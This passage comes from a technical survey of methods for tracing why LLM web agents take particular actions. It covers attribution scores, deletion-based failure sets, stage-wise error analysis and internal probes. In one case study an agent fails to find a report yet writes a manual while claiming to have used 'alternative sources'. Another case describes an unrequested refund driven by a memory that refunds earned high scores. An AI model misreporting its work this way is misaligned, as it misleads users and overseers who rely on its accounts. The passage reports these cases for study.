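Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, describe a method that covers the whole history, which they call agentic attribution. They divide an agent's run into components $C_1, C_2, \ldots$, each of which is one observation or one action. A component can be a user message, a retrieved memory, a tool's output or a thought the agent wrote down. They then reveal the components to the model one at a time and measure how likely the final action $a$ has become:

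$$\psi_i = \log p(a \mid C_1, \ldots, C_i) \qquad g_i = \psi_i - \psi_{i-1}$$

The gain $g_i$ is the increase in the action's log-probability when component $i$ appears. Within a component that has a high gain, the method scores each sentence $s$ in two ways. Let $C$ be the history up to and including that component:

$$\text{Drop}(s) = \log p(a \mid C) - \log p(a \mid C \setminus s)$$

$$\text{Hold}(s) = \log p(a \mid s) - \log p(a \mid C)$$

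The drop is large if the action becomes much less likely without the sentence. The hold is close to zero if the sentence alone makes the action about as likely as the whole history does, and very negative if the sentence alone gives it little support. A sentence's final score is its drop plus its hold.

Suppose an agent chose express delivery, and we want to know why. The probabilities here are invented:

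| Revealed so far | Probability of express | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| The task | 2% | |
| The task and a memory of the last order | 40% | $\ln(0.40/0.02) = 3.00$ |
| The task, the memory and the current page | 50% | $\ln(0.50/0.40) = 0.22$ |

The memory has the highest gain. It contains two sentences, one about the customer's pleasure at an early parcel and one about the parcel's contents:

| Sentence | Probability without it | Probability with it alone | Drop | Hold | Sum |
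|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The customer was pleased that the parcel came early." | 5% | 10% | 2.08 | −1.39 | 0.69 |
| "The parcel contained two lamps." | 38% | 0.1% | 0.05 | −5.99 | −5.94 |

The method would report the first sentence as the main evidence. It compares both sentences with the 40% figure, because it leaves out everything that came after the memory. If the current page also recommended express delivery, the first sentence would get the same score, even though the agent might have chosen express without that sentence.

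The probability given the full history cancels when one adds the drop and the hold:

$$\text{Drop}(s) + \text{Hold}(s) = \log p(a \mid s) - \log p(a \mid C \setminus s)$$

So the sum compares the sentence alone with everything except the sentence. For the first sentence this is $\ln(0.10/0.05) = 0.69$.

### Refunds, Belarus and the size of the test

Qian and colleagues illustrate the method with a customer who asks about a delayed shipment and gets a refund without requesting one. The cause they describe is a memory that earlier refunds had earned high scores, which no search through page items could find. This example isn't among the eight cases they tested.

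One of the eight is a real error. An agent had to identify the country of an article in a library catalogue and wrongly answered Belarus. The component with the highest gain was the first set of search results, and the top sentence in it was the title "Belarusian nation-building in times of war and revolution". The agent had written several times that it hadn't found the answer. The scores indicate what made "Belarus" likely but, like a correction set, they don't show that the agent would have given the right answer without that title.

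In another case, an agent searched for a report, didn't find it, and wrote a training manual anyway, claiming to have used "alternative sources". The user's request, which described the report's findings in detail, had the highest score of any component, so the task wording explains the action better than anything the agent read afterwards.

An agent's own words can also have high gains. When a fitness agent recommended gentle exercises to a user with a knee injury, the top component was the agent's earlier reply about the injury, not the user's report of it. A thought that nearly states the next action will make that action likely, so tracing the cause further back requires repeating the analysis with the thought as the target.

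For a quantitative comparison, five people marked the sentences they thought had most likely contributed to each action, and Qian and colleagues kept only those that all five had marked. The table shows how often each method's top-ranked sentences included at least one of these:

| Method | Top sentence | Top three sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Drop plus hold | 93.75% | 100% |
| Leave-one-out, which uses only the drop | 81.25% | 93.75% |
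| ContextCite, which fits an additive model to many random removals | 81.25% | 93.75% |

The figures in the first column correspond to 15 and 13 hits out of 16, so the methods differ by about two passages. The test also measures agreement with human judgement, which can be wrong about the model, as Carter and colleagues found with beer reviews.

Seven of the eight cases were written for the study, and all eight used the same open model, Llama-3.1-70B. The method also needs the probability of a specified action, which companies that sell model access often don't provide.

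*Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) provides a larger test, with more than 1,300 annotated runs, each with one component marked as the main cause. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) argues against looking for a single main cause, because one action can contain several decisions. For example, when an agent cancels a flight, the choice to cancel may come from the airline's policy and the user's confirmation, while the reservation number comes from the user's first message.

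Web actions have this structure too. The action `fill('12', 'hello')` contains a type of action, a field and a text, and its log-probability is a sum over these parts:

$$\log p(\text{fill}) + \log p(\text{12} \mid \text{fill}) + \log p(\text{hello} \mid \text{fill}, \text{12})$$

Scoring each part of the action separately could show that a label determined which field the agent chose and the task determined what text it entered. The minimal failure set for the date format mixes such parts.

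Liu and colleagues also used small open models to score the history of GPT-4.1 agents, so that they didn't need the acting model's probabilities. Leave-one-out scoring ranked the annotated source first for 32% to 45% of 1,041 questions, depending on the small model. Their own method, which combines gradients with similarity to the question, did so for 38% to 57%. A system that combined three small models and used a language model to settle disagreements did so for 64.5%.

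These figures aren't directly comparable with those of Qian and colleagues, who searched only within components already known to have high scores, but they suggest that finding the right part of a long history is much harder than the eight cases imply. Liu and colleagues also state that they trace the visible record, not the acting model's internal computation.

### Graded scores and yes-or-no sets

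A graded score can show an influence that a minimal failure set misses. Suppose that deleting an item on one page lowers the probability of the correct click from 95% to 60%, and deleting an item on another page lowers it from 52% to 48%. If the agent always takes its most likely action and has only one alternative, only the second deletion changes the click, because the agent was already close to a tie on that page. Yet the first item has more influence, since deleting it lowers the natural log of the probability by 0.46, compared with 0.08 for the second.

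The trouble starts when one adds up scores for separate items. Take a context that consists of only two cues, and suppose that the correct click has a probability of 90% with both and 10% with neither. The easygoing agent needs either cue, and the cautious agent needs both:

| | Easygoing agent | Cautious agent |
|---|---|---|
| Probability with one cue | 90% | 10% |
| Gain of the cue revealed first | 2.20 | 0 |
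| Gain of the cue revealed second | 0 | 2.20 |
| Drop for each cue | 0 | 2.20 |
| Hold for each cue | 0 | −2.20 |
| Drop plus hold | 0 | 0 |
| Drop when both cues go | 2.20 | 2.20 |

Removing both cues has the same effect on both agents, but adding the two separate drops gives 0 for the easygoing agent and 4.40 for the cautious one. The gains add up to the right total, but the credit each cue gets depends entirely on the order in which the cues appear. It would be better to report the drop and the hold side by side, because the combined score is zero for every cue here and doesn't distinguish the two agents, while the separate scores do.

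One can tell the two agents apart by finding all of their minimal failure sets. A reasonable compromise is to search for the sets and then measure the action's probability for each combination of a set's members. A set of two items requires four versions of the page.

Research on game-playing agents shows that the problem with separate scores can be serious. Zuo, Khan and colleagues, in *Why the Agent Made that Decision*, compared methods that highlight the parts of a game screen that an agent's action depends on. The agent should be able to choose the same action from the highlighted parts alone. On Super Mario Bros, a method that alters one small region at a time scored 16.9% on their accuracy measure. RISE, which masks many regions together at random, scored 80.5%, and their own trained method, VisionMask, scored 95.9%.

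The gap was much smaller in a driving simulation, where the one-region method scored 92.7% and VisionMask 98.1%. Scoring regions separately therefore misses more in some tasks than in others. Zuo and colleagues also note that game agents often give several actions nearly equal probabilities, so they train VisionMask to explain why the agent chose one action over the others.

### Planning, grounding and selection

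An agent's decision can also go wrong at different stages. *Detecting Pipeline Failures through Fine-Grained Analysis of Web Agents* (Röder, Juneja and colleagues, 2025) examines SeeAct, an agent that splits a page into sections and works in three stages. In planning, a model describes the next action in words, based on a screenshot. In grounding, it matches this description to an HTML element. Since several sections can each yield an action, a final selection stage chooses one.

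They tested six models on 490 actions from Mind2Web, a collection of recorded web tasks. These are the shares of correct results after each stage for three of the models, all of which are now old:

| Stage | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 70.2% | 56.2% | 56.6% |
| Grounding | 62.9% | 52.9% | 49.3% |
| Selection | 54.3% | 38.6% | 36.5% |

Planning accounts for the largest loss, and selection usually for the next largest. Selection gets harder with more proposals, and its accuracy, averaged across models, fell from 73.1% with two to 56.0% with four. A minimal failure set wouldn't show this effect, because removing a competing proposal helps the agent.

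Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026), in *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, identify low-level execution, rather than high-level planning, as the main bottleneck. The two studies may disagree less than they seem to, because Röder and colleagues count planning as correct only if the description points to the right element on the page, which others might well call execution.

Röder and colleagues hand-sorted the actions by Gemini 1.5 Pro that were scored as errors on one part of the benchmark. Their percentages match a total of 79 errors. About 40 were reasonable actions or filters applied in a different order, 17 were reasoning errors, and 6 seemed to come from faulty labels in the benchmark. In the other 16, the agent couldn't tell similar elements apart, often because the shortened HTML lacked the detail needed to distinguish them.

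Page-item sets could help most with those 16. The stage analysis shows that the agent confused two elements, but not which missing attribute would have distinguished them. A tester could give the agent the full HTML and, if it then succeeds, search for a minimal failure set among the items that the shortening had removed. The set would be directly relevant to an error that occurred in normal use, because missing items caused that error.

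For an agent like SeeAct, the tester should also save the plan before and after each deletion. If the plan stays the same but the chosen element changes, the deleted item mattered for grounding. By default, SeeAct's planning stage uses the screenshot, so deleting an HTML attribute without updating it would test only the later stages.

### Two rules with the same minimal failure set

Even a complete set of deletion tests on a page can leave the agent's method of choosing unknown. Suppose the task is "Save the invoice", and the page has two buttons, "Save" (element 7) and "Cancel" (element 8). Only their texts can be deleted. Consider two simple rules:

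- The word rule clicks the button whose text shares a word with the task. If there is none, it clicks the last button.
- The meaning rule clicks the button whose text describes what the task asks for. If there is none, it clicks the last button.

| Text deleted | Word rule clicks | Meaning rule clicks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 7 |
| "Save" | 8 | 8 |
| "Cancel" | 7 | 7 |
| Both | 8 | 8 |

Both rules have the same minimal failure set, {(7, @text)}, and they agree on every other deletion. Suppose a redesign changes the buttons to "Keep changes" and "Leave without saving the invoice". An agent using the meaning rule clicks the first button, but an agent using the word rule loses the invoice by clicking the second, which shares the words "the invoice" with the task.

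Real models make mistakes that resemble the word rule. *GUI-Perturbed* (2026), which tests models that locate click targets, describes models that click visible text matching the instruction, such as the label "First Name", instead of the input field below it. In *GUI-Primitives* (2026), an instruction names one element but asks for its neighbour. Clicks that land on or near the named element and miss the target account for 37% of the paired failures of Qwen2.5-VL and 25% of those of Claude Opus 4.7. When the instruction names the target itself, such a model could make the same clicks as one that understands the instruction.

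*GUI-Perturbed* reports cases where a model names the correct element in its reasoning but gives invented coordinates for the click. A deletion test would record the failed click but wouldn't show that the model had identified the right element.

A tester can often tell such rules apart without looking inside the model, by changing the wording or making two cues disagree. But the tester has to think of the right page to try, and measurements inside the model could suggest which pages those are.

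### Measurements inside web agents

The most direct evidence comes from *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, which examined 2,071 actions on live websites. In 32.6% of them, the agent named an action that wasn't on the list it had received. The researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to the model's internal activity, to predict these cases.

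The probe worked before the model had written anything, even the short thought that came before each action. Given a randomly chosen invented action and a randomly chosen valid one, it would score the invented one higher about 80% of the time. So some of what leads to the error is already present before the agent states any reasoning.

That doesn't prove that the model has made its decision by then. The probe might only be detecting a difficult page, where errors are more common. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) warns more generally that a model may not use the information that a probe can read from it.

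To test whether the signal affects the action, the researchers pushed the model's internal activity in the direction that the probe associated with valid actions. Doing this when the model began to write the element's identifier corrected 85.4% of invented actions and spoiled 7.0% of valid ones, which is consistent with counts of 35 of 41 and 9 of 129. The same kind of push at the end of the prompt corrected at most 41.5% of invented actions, so the signal at that earlier point gives much less control over the outcome.

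This is good evidence that the direction influences the action, but a "corrected" action is one that appears on the list, and it may not be the right one for the task. The direction also depends partly on formatting. When the researchers presented the available actions as a numbered list instead of JSON, a structured data format, the same push corrected only 58.1% of invented actions.

The responsible parts of the model were harder to find. The researchers strengthened some attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and weakened some of the feed-forward layers that process it. Their best combination corrected 8.9% of invented actions. The computation seems to be spread over many parts of the model, so an effective way to change the action still doesn't explain how the model chose it.

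In cases where the agent invented an element called "Search", adding noise to the representation of the action list lowered the probability of that word to 0.33, compared with about 0.67 when the noise was added to the task description. The invented element therefore depended on the list of real actions, but the test didn't show which entries mattered. In the later layers, the Chinese word for "search" often appeared before the English one, which suggests that the model represented the idea of searching before it selected a label.

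Studies of attention also suggest that information is spread widely within a model. *GUI-AIMA* (2025) describes a model that uses its attention to locate click targets and gives each attention head a weight. Using only the top 30% of heads by weight, it was right 91.0% of the time on ScreenSpot-v2, a test of finding interface elements, which is almost the same as with all heads. Using only the bottom 30%, it was right 76.6% of the time. The weights identify the more useful heads, but the others carry much of the same information. Removing one head at a time could therefore fail to show what that head contributes, just as removing one page item at a time can.

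No published work seems to combine these measurements with minimal failure sets. The published sets come from commercial models, whose internal activity outsiders can't examine. Qwen3.5-122B, the open model that Enomoto and colleagues ran on the same tasks, would be a natural choice for building new sets. An experimenter could then delete each item in a set and see whether the model's internal activity changes before the plan, during grounding, or only as it writes the action.
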